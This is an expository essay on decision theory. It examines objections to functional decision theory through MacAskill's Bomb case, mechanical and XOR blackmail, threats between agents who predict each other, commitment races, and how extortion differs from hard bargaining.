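MacAskill's main objection to FDT is a case in which an agent who chooses updatelessly dies. She must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to predict which box she would take, and put a bomb in Left only if the simulated agent took Right. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. She left the agent a note to tell her that she had predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

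MacAskill also removes any reason to think about the future. The agent is the last person in the universe, she has a happy life, and nobody will ever predict her again. CDT and EDT both tell her to pay $100 and take Right. FDT tells her to take Left. Let D be the amount in dollars that she would give to avoid burning to death. Scored before the prediction, the expected losses are:

- Taking Left: D ÷ 10²⁴, because there is a bomb only if the predictor errs
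- Taking Right: $100

Taking Left has the lower expected loss unless D is more than $10²⁶. If she values her life at a billion dollars, taking Left costs her a quadrillionth of a dollar on average. FDT therefore recommends taking Left, even though she can see the bomb.

This violates the principle MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of how much utility each act would bring should choose the act that brings the most. MacAskill regards this as one of the most basic constraints on any decision theory, because an agent who knows what each act would bring doesn't need expected utility. Some people object that one should never be completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill answers that an agent may treat her evidence as certain, and that otherwise one could restate the principle for agents who are nearly certain.

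FDT also violates Guaranteed Payoffs when it recommends leaving $1,000 beside a visible million, paying the driver after arriving, or refusing a blackmailer whose letter has already come. These violations follow from updateless choice in general, and Bomb is an extreme example. A defender of FDT has to reject the principle, since accepting it would mean rejecting all of these recommendations. MacAskill thinks FDT's advice in Bomb is much harder to believe than even the worst advice from CDT or EDT.

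### What the predictor simulated

FDT's recommendation depends on what the simulated agent sees, which MacAskill leaves open. A commenter on his essay distinguishes two cases. In the first, the simulation sees no bomb in Left and takes Left, since doing so is free and safe. A real agent who sees a bomb can then infer that the predictor made a mistake. Her response to seeing a bomb had no influence on the prediction, so even an updateless theory recommends Right. FDT recommends Left only in the second case, where the simulation also sees a bomb.

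Readers raised a further difficulty with the note in the comments on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025). An agent could decide to do the opposite of whatever the note says. The predictor would then be wrong every time she left a truthful note, so she could not leave one for every agent and still err only once in 10²⁴ cases. One commenter concluded that MacAskill had worked out FDT's answer to a problem without a note and applied it to a problem with one. He argued that FDT recommends Right on most assumptions about when notes appear and how often they are true.

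The rule from the transparent-box problem can repair these flaws in the story. Suppose the predictor predicts only what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and puts one there if it predicts Right. An agent who would take Left then almost never sees a bomb, and one who would take Right almost always pays $100. FDT again recommends taking Left, even when the agent can see the bomb.

The predictor's extreme accuracy is harder to replace. If the agent values her life at $10 million, FDT recommends Left only if someone who would take Left has less than a one in 100,000 chance of finding a bomb there. Almost anyone would have greater doubts than that about a story with a dead predictor and a note, and FDT would then recommend Right. This makes the advice less alarming in practice, but it does not answer MacAskill, who asks what FDT implies for an agent without such doubts.

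### Whether the agent is really facing the bomb

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts that FDT recommends Left and argues that this is correct. People who would take Left avoid the bomb and save $100 in all but one of 10²⁴ cases. The post quotes a comparison with passengers on a plane that crashed. It would be unfair to call them foolish for boarding, because their decision should be judged by what they knew at the time.

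The comparison supports the policy of taking Left, but it does not fit the choice that MacAskill describes. The agent knows about the bomb before she chooses, so she is more like someone who boards after seeing that the engine is on fire than like the passengers, who did not know that the plane would crash.

One commenter on the *Defense* thought the two sides were reading different problems. Most readers assume the situation described is really happening, while for a defender of UDT the agent's policy helps determine whether it happens. A predictor can work out what an agent would do on seeing the bomb even if she never sees it, just as one can ask what she would do if the sky turned green. Another commenter objected that whatever is happening to an agent must be real. The defender answered that seeming to see something does not prove it is happening, because a predictor's model of the agent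 would also seem to see it.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* develops this answer. It compares Bomb to a case in which a coin toss determines which of two identical rooms the agent wakes up in. In one room, taking a box wins $10,000, and in the other it costs $100. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average. Asking what she should do if she is in the bad room would be pointless, because she cannot tell which room she is in. Similarly, the simulated agent in Bomb sees everything the real one sees, so the real agent cannot know that she is not the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking Left leads the predictor to leave Left empty.

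This reply is better than it may first appear. Suppose an agent is sure that she would take Left and that the simulation always sees a bomb. The real agent sees a bomb only if the predictor errs, so if she sees one, she should be almost certain that she is the simulation.

But the reply depends on the predictor's method. A reader suggested replacing the simulation with a careful analysis of the agent's brain. FDT would still recommend Left because the prediction would still depend on her decision function, and another reader confirmed that the recommendation does not rely on her wondering whether she is a simulation. But she would have no particular reason to doubt that she was the real person. One could insist that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent is itself conscious, but this is a substantial claim about the mind that FDT does not otherwise need.

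The reply also assumes that the agent cares what happens to someone else. The commenter who asked what the simulation sees points out that a purely selfish agent could reason: "If I am the simulation, I will cease to exist as soon as I choose, so my choice makes no difference to me. If I am real, taking Left will kill me." She would take Right. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world and does not mark which person in a history is "me". The commenter thinks this is acceptable for designing an AI but a problem if the theory is meant to advise humans, who plausibly care about themselves in this way.

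### Judging the policy beforehand

Demski defends FDT's advice without saying that the agent might be a simulation. He thinks a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and that one should score agents over everything that could happen on the way. Under the probabilities MacAskill himself stipulates, someone who would take Left is almost certain to do better than someone who would take Right. Demski compares people who complain about the bomb to a gambler who makes an excellent bet, loses, and then calls the bet irrational.

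MacAskill objected to an earlier version of this standard with an example about sandwiches. Suppose he once thought he preferred avocado to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. His earlier beliefs favor avocado, yet he should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that one should use the earlier beliefs to compare policies, and the best policy by those beliefs was to eat whichever he turned out to prefer. An updateless agent therefore chooses hummus, just as it learns from the balls in Dai's urn.

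This answers the sandwich example but not Bomb. A gambler places his bet before the dice fall and has nothing left to decide when he complains, whereas the agent in Bomb can still pay $100 and live. To recommend Left, a defender has to say that the merits of a policy give the agent a reason to follow it even when she knows that doing so will kill her and benefit nobody. In the one case in 10²⁴ where she faces the bomb, the $100 savings that justify the policy would all have come in situations that did not occur. MacAskill sees no reason to judge a theory by how well its followers do in possible worlds they are not in.

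MacAskill suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares have confused a criterion of rightness, which specifies what makes an act right, with a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. In chess, the criterion for winning is checkmate, but a good player relies on rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be criteria for acts, whereas most of the arguments for FDT concern which procedure an agent would do best to have. He prefers a view he calls global CDT, which judges acts, characters and rules separately by their expected effects. On this view, it can be right to become someone who would pay Parfit's driver, even though the act of paying is a mistake.

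Demski replies that this distinction does not remove the tension. An agent using CDT or EDT to choose a procedure for later problems would often choose FDT, whereas an agent using FDT would stay with it. He thinks that the best procedures should lead to the best policies, and the best policies to the best acts. MacAskill denies that they must, because he thinks a rational disposition can produce an irrational act. Someone who agrees with him can accept every figure in FDT's calculation for Bomb, and even wish she had been disposed to take Left when the predictor examined her, but she will still take Right and pay the $100, as the predictor almost certainly foresaw.

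## Blackmail by a reliable predictor

Once a blackmailer has made a threat, refusing to pay often leaves the victim worse off than paying. But a blackmailer who expects a refusal may never make the threat. Refusing then has the same structure as one-boxing. It is causally suboptimal once the threat has been made, but globally optimal because a policy of refusing keeps the threat from arising.

### A program that only a payment can stop

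In the mechanical blackmail problem of Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and the agent. He has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the agent within 24 hours can stop it. He does not want to incriminate himself, so he starts the program only if he predicts that she will pay, and his predictions are perfect. The program automatically sends her a letter when it starts. Should she pay once she has the letter?

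The case comes from Soares and Fallenstein, who called it counterfactual blackmail. In their version, the agent is an artificial trader that has made a fortune on the stock market, and the blackmailer is a researcher who has its source code. He can release a virus that will crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent sends him $100 million within a day.

The table shows what the agent loses in Yudkowsky and Soares's version:

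| | Blackmailer expects payment (letter comes) | Blackmailer expects refusal (no letter) |
|---|---|---|
| **Would pay on getting a letter** | $1,000 | $0 |
| **Would refuse on getting a letter** | $1,000,000 | $0 |

When the prediction is held fixed, paying is never worse than refusing, just as taking both boxes is never worse in Newcomb's problem. Paying saves $999,000 in the first column and makes no difference in the second. But if the predictor is perfect, people who would pay lose $1,000 and people who would refuse lose nothing.

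CDT recommends paying because the program is already running. EDT also recommends paying, since the agent knows from the letter that the program is running and her choice is no further evidence about that. The blackmailer can foresee this reasoning, so he can safely threaten followers of either theory. Followers of both theories would pay to bind themselves to refuse if they could do so before he made his prediction.

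Fiona, who follows FDT, considers what would happen if her decision function returned "pay" or "refuse" on seeing a letter. If it returned "pay", the blackmailer would foresee payment and start the program, and she would lose $1,000. If it returned "refuse", he would foresee refusal and do nothing. Her function therefore returns "refuse", and no letter comes.

The same reasoning leads her to one-box in the transparent-box problem, but there she nearly always gives up $1,000 and receives $1 million. If the blackmailer can make mistakes, she would rarely have to give up anything, but when she did, a policy adopted to save $1,000 would cost her an extra $999,000.

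### How often the blackmailer may be wrong

Suppose the blackmailer always recognizes people who would pay, but wrongly expects payment from a fraction e of those who would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1,000, and refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average. FDT therefore recommends refusing if e is below 0.1% and paying if it is above. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a 0.09% error rate, where refusing costs $900 on average. They add that Fiona would pay at 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110, so they must have meant 0.11%, where it costs $1,100.

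At an error rate of 0.09%, nine out of 10,000 refusers receive a letter and lose $1,000,000 each, or $9 million in total, while 10,000 people who would pay lose $1,000 each, or $10 million in total. Under FDT, each of the nine should still refuse, even though she can work out from her letter that the blackmailer has misjudged her and paying would save her $999,000.

More generally, the threshold is the sum demanded divided by the damage threatened. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, it is two-thirds if the damage is exactly $150 million, so their trader should refuse to pay even a researcher who wrongly expects half of all refusers to pay. The threshold is lower if the blackmailer also fails to threaten some of the people who would pay. If he threatens everyone regardless of what he predicts, refusing doesn't prevent the threat, and FDT recommends paying.

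Even when a letter arrives by mistake, Fiona calculates that she should not switch to CDT for a day. If she were disposed to switch on receiving a letter, she would pay whenever she received one, and blackmailers would threaten her more often.

Soares and Fallenstein attribute the refusal to policy selection. A version of CDT that chose a whole policy before the prediction would also refuse, since the policy would influence what the blackmailer expects. They then describe retro blackmail, a case where choosing a policy before the prediction is not enough. The researcher already has a copy of the trader's original code and will base his prediction on it. Before he decides whether to release the virus, the trader has a chance to rewrite itself so that it can never pay.

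Under CDT, the trader declines the rewrite because it treats the researcher's model of its original code as independent of what it does now. If the modelled trader would keep the ability to pay, the virus is coming anyway, and the rewrite would turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. A trader certain of this would pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. A trader that expects the modelled version to make the same decision it does accepts the rewrite, and the researcher leaves it alone. To refuse blackmail in this case, the trader must both choose between policies and suppose that the model's output changes with its own.

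### A letter that brings news of termites

A second case from Soares and Fallenstein separates FDT from EDT without separating it from CDT. It is now usually called XOR blackmail, after the programmer's term for "exactly one of these two". A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter only if exactly one of these statements holds:

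- There are no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and she will not pay him on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule. If the predictor never errs, there are four possible situations:

| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| **Would pay on getting a letter** | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
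| **Would refuse on getting a letter** | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

If she receives the letter, paying implies that she has no termites, and refusing implies that she does. EDT therefore counts paying as a loss of $1,000 and refusing as a loss of $1,000,000. It recommends paying, even though paying has no effect on whether she has termites.

The cost of this advice is easiest to see before any letter arrives. Let p be the probability of termites. The expected losses are:

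- Policy of paying: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000
- Policy of refusing: p × $1,000,000

A policy of paying costs an extra (1 − p) × $1,000 on average and doesn't prevent termites. Among 1,000 homeowners with a 10% chance of termites, about 100 will have them whatever their policy is. If all of them would pay, the 900 or so without termites each hand over $1,000, for a total of about $900,000. The amounts are larger in Soares and Fallenstein's original version, where a trader faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the researcher asks for $100 million. A policy of refusing loses $600,000 on average, and a policy of paying loses $100.2 million.

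In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to calling this blackmail, because the predictor did not put the termites there and does not threaten to. The predictor sells what looks like good news. He can check which buildings are sound and then write to those owners who follow EDT, whose payments make his letters true. Someone who would refuse to pay receives a letter only if she has termites, so for her it is a free and valuable warning.

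### Two reasons to refuse the letter

CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, but they differ about what would have happened if the homeowner had paid. Suppose that Carl, who follows CDT, has received the letter, refused, and found termites. He believes that if he had paid, he would still have had the letter and the termites, and would also have lost $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the letter would then have been false, so Carl is imagining a mistake by a predictor who never makes mistakes. They consider this the same fault that leads CDT to recommend two-boxing.

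Fiona would answer that if she were going to pay, the predictor would have foreseen it and sent no letter, but she would still have termites. Her map has an arrow from her decision function to the letter but none to the termites. Her choice determines only whether she gets letters when the house is sound or when it is infested, and it would be foolish to pay $1,000 to get them when it is sound.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* describes FDT's reasoning slightly differently, counting a loss of $1,001,000 for an agent who has termites and would pay. That figure fits Carl's reasoning but not FDT's, because an accurate predictor would not have written to this agent and she would have paid nothing. Her loss should be $1,000,000, so paying and refusing are equally bad if there are termites, and refusing is still $1,000 better if there are none.

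### Whether evidential decision theorists can answer

Lewis charged in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", and many critics think the termite letter proves him right. Two standard defences of EDT also fail here. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the predictor chose when to write based on what the agent will do, so the tickle defence fails because refusing remains evidence of termites however well she knows her own desires. They say ratification does not help either, since an agent who is certain that she will pay still regards refusing as proof of termites.

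An evidential decision theorist can instead defend paying. Among people who hold the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, and everyone can foresee this. In Newcomb's problem, Ahmed compares the payoffs of people who had the same information when they chose, and the same comparison favours paying here. Critics will answer that the comparison is misleading because the predictor writes to payers only when their houses are sound. But a one-boxer who gives that answer has to explain why the predictor's selection matters here and not in Newcomb's problem. On FDT, the cases differ because the contents of the opaque box depend on the agent's decision function and the termites do not. On CDT, the cases are alike because neither the contents nor the termites depend causally on the agent's choice.

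Another answer is to apply EDT to policies. Before any letter arrives, a policy of paying is no evidence for or against termites, so EDT recommends a policy of refusing. Someone who follows that policy when a letter arrives keeps her $1,000, without having to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give. But she has then accepted updateless choice, which also commits her to taking the box with the bomb in MacAskill's case, as FDT recommends.

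Ahmed has also replied to Lewis's charge that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) report in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that he distinguishes several meanings of the charge. Some would apply to every standard theory, while others would not apply even to EDT. He would reserve the charge for a theory that recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, which EDT does not recommend.

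Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill but think EDT still mismanages the news. They count the termite letter as evidence for this, but they consider its exotic predictor a weakness, so they offer a case without one. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will free him if it landed heads and torture him if tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes in his cell. It is normally green with 90% probability after heads and red with 90% probability after tails. When John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red, and he sees red now.

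If John does not pay, he should be 90% confident that the coin landed tails. If he does pay, he might be in the second round after a green light in the first, in which case the two lights cancel out and the chance of tails is 50%. His overall confidence in tails if he pays is therefore between 50% and 90%. He cares far more about torture than about a dollar, so EDT recommends paying. But the coin has already landed and no later decision depends on the light, so paying only makes the signal less informative. CDT and FDT both recommend keeping the dollar.

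This case needs no outside predictor, but it depends on how someone with memory loss should interpret what he sees. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that on one view of such evidence, paying would not make John any less confident of torture, and their argument would fail. They also think a ratification requirement would probably change EDT's advice, though they distrust such requirements for sometimes ruling out every option. The termite letter has neither complication, so the objection to paying is simpler there, even though the predictor is an odder device.

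### Ruin for the sake of a dollar

Critics of FDT can also make refusing look absurd. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz lowers the blackmailer's demand to $1. A single payment will keep secret something the agent has done that would ruin her if it became public. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. Under FDT, she should refuse, because people who would refuse are unlikely to receive such threats. Schwarz asks how that could be relevant to someone who has already received one, for whom "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

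He adds that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so a follower of FDT may find herself in this position. He also assumes she is certain that she will never be in a similar position again, so refusing would not discourage anyone else from blackmailing her.

A reader correctly replied in 2022 that FDT pays if the demand is small enough for the blackmailer's error rate. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Few real blackmailers know their victims that well, but Schwarz answered that some possible blackmailer does, which is enough for his objection. At one error in ten million, a policy of refusing costs ten cents on average. FDT would then recommend that a threatened agent accept ruin to follow a policy that saves 90 cents.

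Another reader had argued in 2019 that an infallible blackmailer could never threaten anyone who followed FDT, so the case would be impossible. If the blackmailer could err, the reader argued, cases where CDT does better would be rarer than cases where FDT does better. Schwarz replied that he had meant a fallible blackmailer, and that average success across a population is not the right test of a decision theory.

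A third reply, which a reader brought to Schwarz's blog from LessWrong in 2020, is that the threatened agent may be only a hypothetical person whose reaction the blackmailer is considering, and very probably is if she refuses. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He roughly understood the reply but found no argument that it mattered to rational choice. As in the Bomb case, the reply is also much weaker if the blackmailer has only studied the agent's character.

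Schwarz says that his example is "not much of an objection", since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. But it does show that a defender of FDT has to rely on the merits of the policy alone, as in the Bomb case. She cannot appeal to deterrence, because the threatened agent has no future blackmailers to deter, and she cannot treat this blackmailer's prediction as still open.

### Pride and revenge

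Resisting blackmail may not require a new decision theory. Schwarz suggests changing what the agent wants instead. If a man is so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and his blackmailer than give in, he should refuse under CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this has no reason to threaten him. In mechanical blackmail, refusing would have to be worth more than $999,000 to him for its own sake. If revenge were his only motive, he would have to value each dollar the blackmailer loses at slightly more than 99.9 cents of his own money.

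Schwarz uses this idea to answer an argument from evolution. Situations like blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma have probably been common in human history, so one might expect natural selection to have favoured creatures who choose as FDT recommends. He replies that selection could have given them pride and concern for others instead, and he refers readers to work by Brian Skyrms and Simon Blackburn. To build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would make it follow CDT and care what happens to other people. It would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never arise.

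The reader who had raised the question of small demands objected that this confuses goals with strategies. We can judge a strategy only by how well it serves given goals, and we can't do that if we may change the goals whenever the strategy does badly. But Schwarz uses pride to answer the claim that only an agent with something like FDT could keep blackmailers away, and it answers that claim well. The objection would be decisive if he were using pride to show that CDT gives selfish agents good advice about blackmail, but he already thinks that a selfish agent should pay.

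The two designs would still behave differently. In mechanical blackmail, a follower of FDT pays once the blackmailer's error rate passes 0.1%. A man whose pride is worth more than $999,000 to him refuses at any error rate, so he loses $1,000,000 whenever a blackmailer misjudges him. CDT tells a threatened agent to pay, but Soares and Fallenstein observe that it also recommends building agents that refuse. An engineer who followed that recommendation could install either pride or FDT, and if she cared only about the agent's money, her choice would depend partly on how often blackmailers make mistakes.

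## Threats between agents who predict each other

In mechanical blackmail, Fiona can safely refuse because the blackmailer follows a fixed rule and threatens only people he expects to pay. A blackmailer who chooses her own policy might threaten people even if she expects them to refuse. Her victim then has to predict her policy too, and the advice to choose the best output no longer determines who should give in.

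### A game with two policies

The payoffs in *Factors of extortion scenarios* suit a small example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500, and she can threaten to press it unless he sends her $1,000. Suppose for now that she always carries out a threat if he refuses, and that each can foresee the other's policy. The table gives Alice's gain or loss first and Bob's second:

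| | Bob pays if threatened | Bob refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice always threatens** | +$1,000, −$1,000 | −$500, −$10,000 |
| **Alice threatens only if she predicts payment** | +$1,000, −$1,000 | $0, $0 |
| **Alice never threatens** | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

Two policies are in equilibrium if neither person could do better by changing only his or her own. "Always threaten, pay" is an equilibrium, because Alice is getting as much as she can and Bob would lose $10,000 instead of $1,000 if he refused. "Threaten only if payment is predicted, refuse" is another. Alice would lose $500 if she always threatened and gain nothing if she never did, and Bob would lose $1,000 if he became willing to pay. ("Never threaten, refuse" is also an equilibrium, with the same payoffs.)

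If Bob follows FDT and is sure that Alice always threatens, his best output is to pay. If he is sure that she threatens only people who would pay, his best output is to refuse. FDT gives the right answer in each case, but it does not determine which case he is in. Twins in a prisoner's dilemma avoid this problem because their choices match, but Alice and Bob have different options, so they have no shared output to choose.

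One argument that seems to favour Bob holds his policy fixed, as the dominance argument for two-boxing holds the prediction fixed. Whether he pays or refuses, Alice does at least as well by threatening selectively as by always threatening, and she does $500 better if he refuses. But if Bob would pay someone who always threatens and refuse someone who threatens selectively, Alice gets $1,000 by always threatening and nothing by threatening selectively.

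Alice and Bob can both lose money when they have to guess each other's policies. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that Alice always threatens, and that otherwise she is selective. Refusing costs him $500 on average and paying costs $1,000, so he refuses. He would pay if the chance were above 10%. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob would give in to someone who always threatens, and that otherwise he would refuse. Always threatening is then worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $500 = $250 to her on average, so she does it. She would do the same at any chance above one in three. Each has chosen the best policy given their beliefs, but together they lose $10,500.

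### Why anyone would carry out a refused threat

Once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gains her nothing. If she follows CDT and cannot commit to pressing it in advance, she will not press it. Bob can foresee this and refuse, so the threat is worthless.

Thomas Schelling made this problem of credibility central to *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960. He showed that an agent can gain by giving up options. Alice can make her threat believable by connecting the button to a machine that only a payment can stop. The target of a threat can also give up options. In an example from Parfit, who devised the hitchhiker problem, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens a safe. The man remembers Schelling's book and takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. He then begs the robber to go ahead, so the robber can no longer get anything by threatening him.

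Agents that follow logical decision theories don't need the machine or the drug. Updateless choice makes Bob's refusal credible, but it can also make Alice's threat credible. She too may act on the policy that was best beforehand, even though pressing the button now only costs her money.

Reputation is a more ordinary reason to carry out a threat. In a game that Reinhard Selten published in 1978, a chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If he stays out, the chain store gets 5 units and he gets 1. If he opens one, the chain store can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives both nothing.

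A store that scared off every competitor would get 100 units. But in the last town it has nobody left to deter, so it will share the market. The competitor in the nineteenth town knows that a price war against him would not protect the last town, so he enters too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first town. All 20 competitors enter and the store gets 40 units. Selten could not fault this logic, but he said that in the store's place he would fight the early competitors anyway. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that this can be rational if competitors have a small suspicion that the store might like price wars, because fighting early keeps that suspicion alive.

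Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* applies similar reasoning to blackmail. If Alice has 20 possible victims and the first, Bob, refuses, she can spend $500 to destroy his money and then hope to collect $19,000 from the others. She might even want one of them to refuse. Being known never to pay doesn't protect Bob, because she would be punishing him to impress the others. The incentives reverse when many possible blackmailers face one target, such as a government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists. The target then has a strong reason to refuse, and each blackmailer has no other victims to impress. With many people on both sides, Armstrong expects several stable outcomes and finds it hard to predict which will occur.

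### Commitment races

If each side can choose a policy, each wants the other to be the one who adapts. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) calls agents bullies and cowards if they care only about the consequences of their acts and not about how they came to face their options. They are bullies because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The first to throw her steering wheel out of the window wins, since the other driver must then swerve or crash.

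When agents predict each other, the one who commits knowing less about the other in effect moves first, whether or not she acts earlier. If Bob works out Alice's policy before he fixes his own, he will adapt to it, and if Alice foresees this, she will always threaten. Bob would do better to commit to refusing before he thinks about Alice, but she has the same reason to commit to threatening before she thinks about him. If they both do this, they end up in the cell of the table that is worst for both.

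Agents can end up in conflict without being aggressive. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but disagree about what counts as bullying. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose two people are dividing $100, and the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives each $50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first $66.67 and the second $33.33. If each has committed to the rule that favours him, they demand $116.67 between them, and each regards the other as the bully.

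Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee this and make wiser commitments, because the pressure to commit early pushes them to act before they have become wise. Both agents would benefit if both waited and learned more, but each gains by committing while the other waits. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She was lucky that she could not bind herself to do it. He worries most about AI systems because they might bind themselves simply by changing their own code, though he is not certain that the problem is serious.

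### Refusing whatever depends on one's giving in

A popular remedy is to refuse any demand that the other side makes only because one might give in. If Alice makes threats only when she predicts they will work, this policy keeps Bob safe. If everyone knew that everyone followed it, nobody would have a reason to make threats except to impress others.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) thinks the most important mistake in this debate is to assume that one's own policy determines how the other side responds. For example, Bob wants to refuse whatever Alice's policy is, so that she cannot exploit him. But he shouldn't be confident that she will adapt to his policy, because she may have ignored it for the same reason.

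Defenders of the remedy could hope that all sufficiently capable agents reason alike, so that Bob's decision to be fair is linked to Alice's. DiGiovanni doubts that the link would be strong enough. Two agents can both follow FDT and still model the situation differently or notice different evidence about each other. There is also no single best way to bargain that they would all eventually discover, because the best way depends on the other agent. An agent who has mostly met people who give in will learn different habits from one who has mostly met people who fight.

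Yudkowsky has proposed a softer form of refusal for the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide $10 and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. A responder who thinks $5 is fair should accept a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so the proposer does better by asking for $5, but the two still usually reach a deal if the proposer demands $6. Bob could similarly pay Alice slightly less than a third of the time. Threatening him would then lose her a little money on average, so she won't do it if she takes his policy into account. If she threatens him anyway, he loses about $7,000 on average, which is less than the $10,000 he would lose by always refusing but much more than he would lose by paying.

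Yudkowsky also proposes a procedure for people who disagree about fairness. Each side responds to an unacceptable offer with a series of counteroffers rather than a fight. The counteroffers get worse for the side making them and slightly worse for the other side, until the two series meet. This wastes a little, but neither side can gain by starting with a greedier demand. DiGiovanni agrees that this works if both sides accept the procedure, but a side that is confident the other will back down has a reason to refuse. Agreeing would show the other side that there will be no costly fight, and the other side might then demand more. The other side could promise not to raise its demands, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded in a situation that never arose.

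### Threats and hard bargains

A policy of refusing threats also requires some way to recognize a threat. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Armstrong defines one by comparing outcomes with a default, which is what happens if nobody makes a demand. Alice's demand is extortion if it meets these conditions:

- Alice does best if Bob surrenders, and Bob would prefer the default to surrendering.
- Carrying out the threat would be worse for Alice than backing down, and also worse than the default.
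- Carrying out the threat would leave Bob worse off than the default.

The last condition separates extortion from a hard bargain. A buyer who walks away from a deal leaves the seller where he started, whereas Alice would leave Bob much poorer by pressing the button. The definition does not imply that extortion is always unjust. Armstrong thinks many boycotts during the civil rights movement would count as extorting fair treatment, depending on the default one chooses.

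People often disagree about the default. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was that there were no nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviets thought it was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. Similarly, a photographer who sells an adulterous couple pictures of themselves looks like a blackmailer. But if the couple happened to be in the background of a picture he was taking of someone else, he could say he was charging a fee for not using it.

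The payoffs alone cannot settle the matter. Suppose Bob's $10,000 house is on fire, and only Alice can put it out. If the house burns down, she will lose a $500 fence. She asks for $1,000 to put out the fire. If Bob pays, she gains $1,000 and he loses $1,000. If he refuses and she lets the house burn, she loses $500 and he loses $10,000. These are the same payoffs as in the button case.

One test of extortion is whether Bob would be better off if Alice had never been there. By this test, she isn't extorting him in the case of the fire, since without her he would lose the house. Another test is whether he would be better off if she knew that he would never pay. By this test she is extorting him, because she would then put out the fire for free to save her fence. The policy of refusing demands that are made only because one would give in relies on the second test, so under it Bob would refuse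 a price that many people would consider a bargain.

The second test also goes wrong in ordinary trade. Suppose Alice has no fence and it costs her $500 to put out the fire. She and Bob can gain $9,500 together if they agree on a price. She asks for more than $500 only because he might pay it, and he offers less than $10,000 only because she might accept it. If both refuse to give in to such demands, the house burns down. They need a view of what price is fair before they can say which of them is making a threat, and they can't get that view from the rule against giving in.

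Programs that cooperate by proof don't remove this difficulty. As DiGiovanni points out, the players in a prisoner's dilemma both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need a reliable way to reach it. Alice and Bob both want to avoid the fire, but each prefers a different deal.

Armstrong is less pessimistic about defaults than his examples suggest. He thinks having a default that everyone knows matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust their expectations to it. Reputation also helps in trade, because people will avoid a trader known for wrecking deals, whereas a blackmailer may benefit from being known to carry out threats.

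### Whether updateless choice settles conflict

Under UDT, an agent in such a conflict can think for as long as she likes and then do whatever a wiser version of her earlier self would have committed to. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent foolish commitments, such as those of an agent who had never heard of a rival standard of fairness. But two updateless agents who each decline to adapt to the other's demands are in effect playing Chicken without responding to each other's moves. Each will drive straight if she initially thought the other was likely enough to swerve, and nothing guarantees that their initial beliefs will keep them from colliding.

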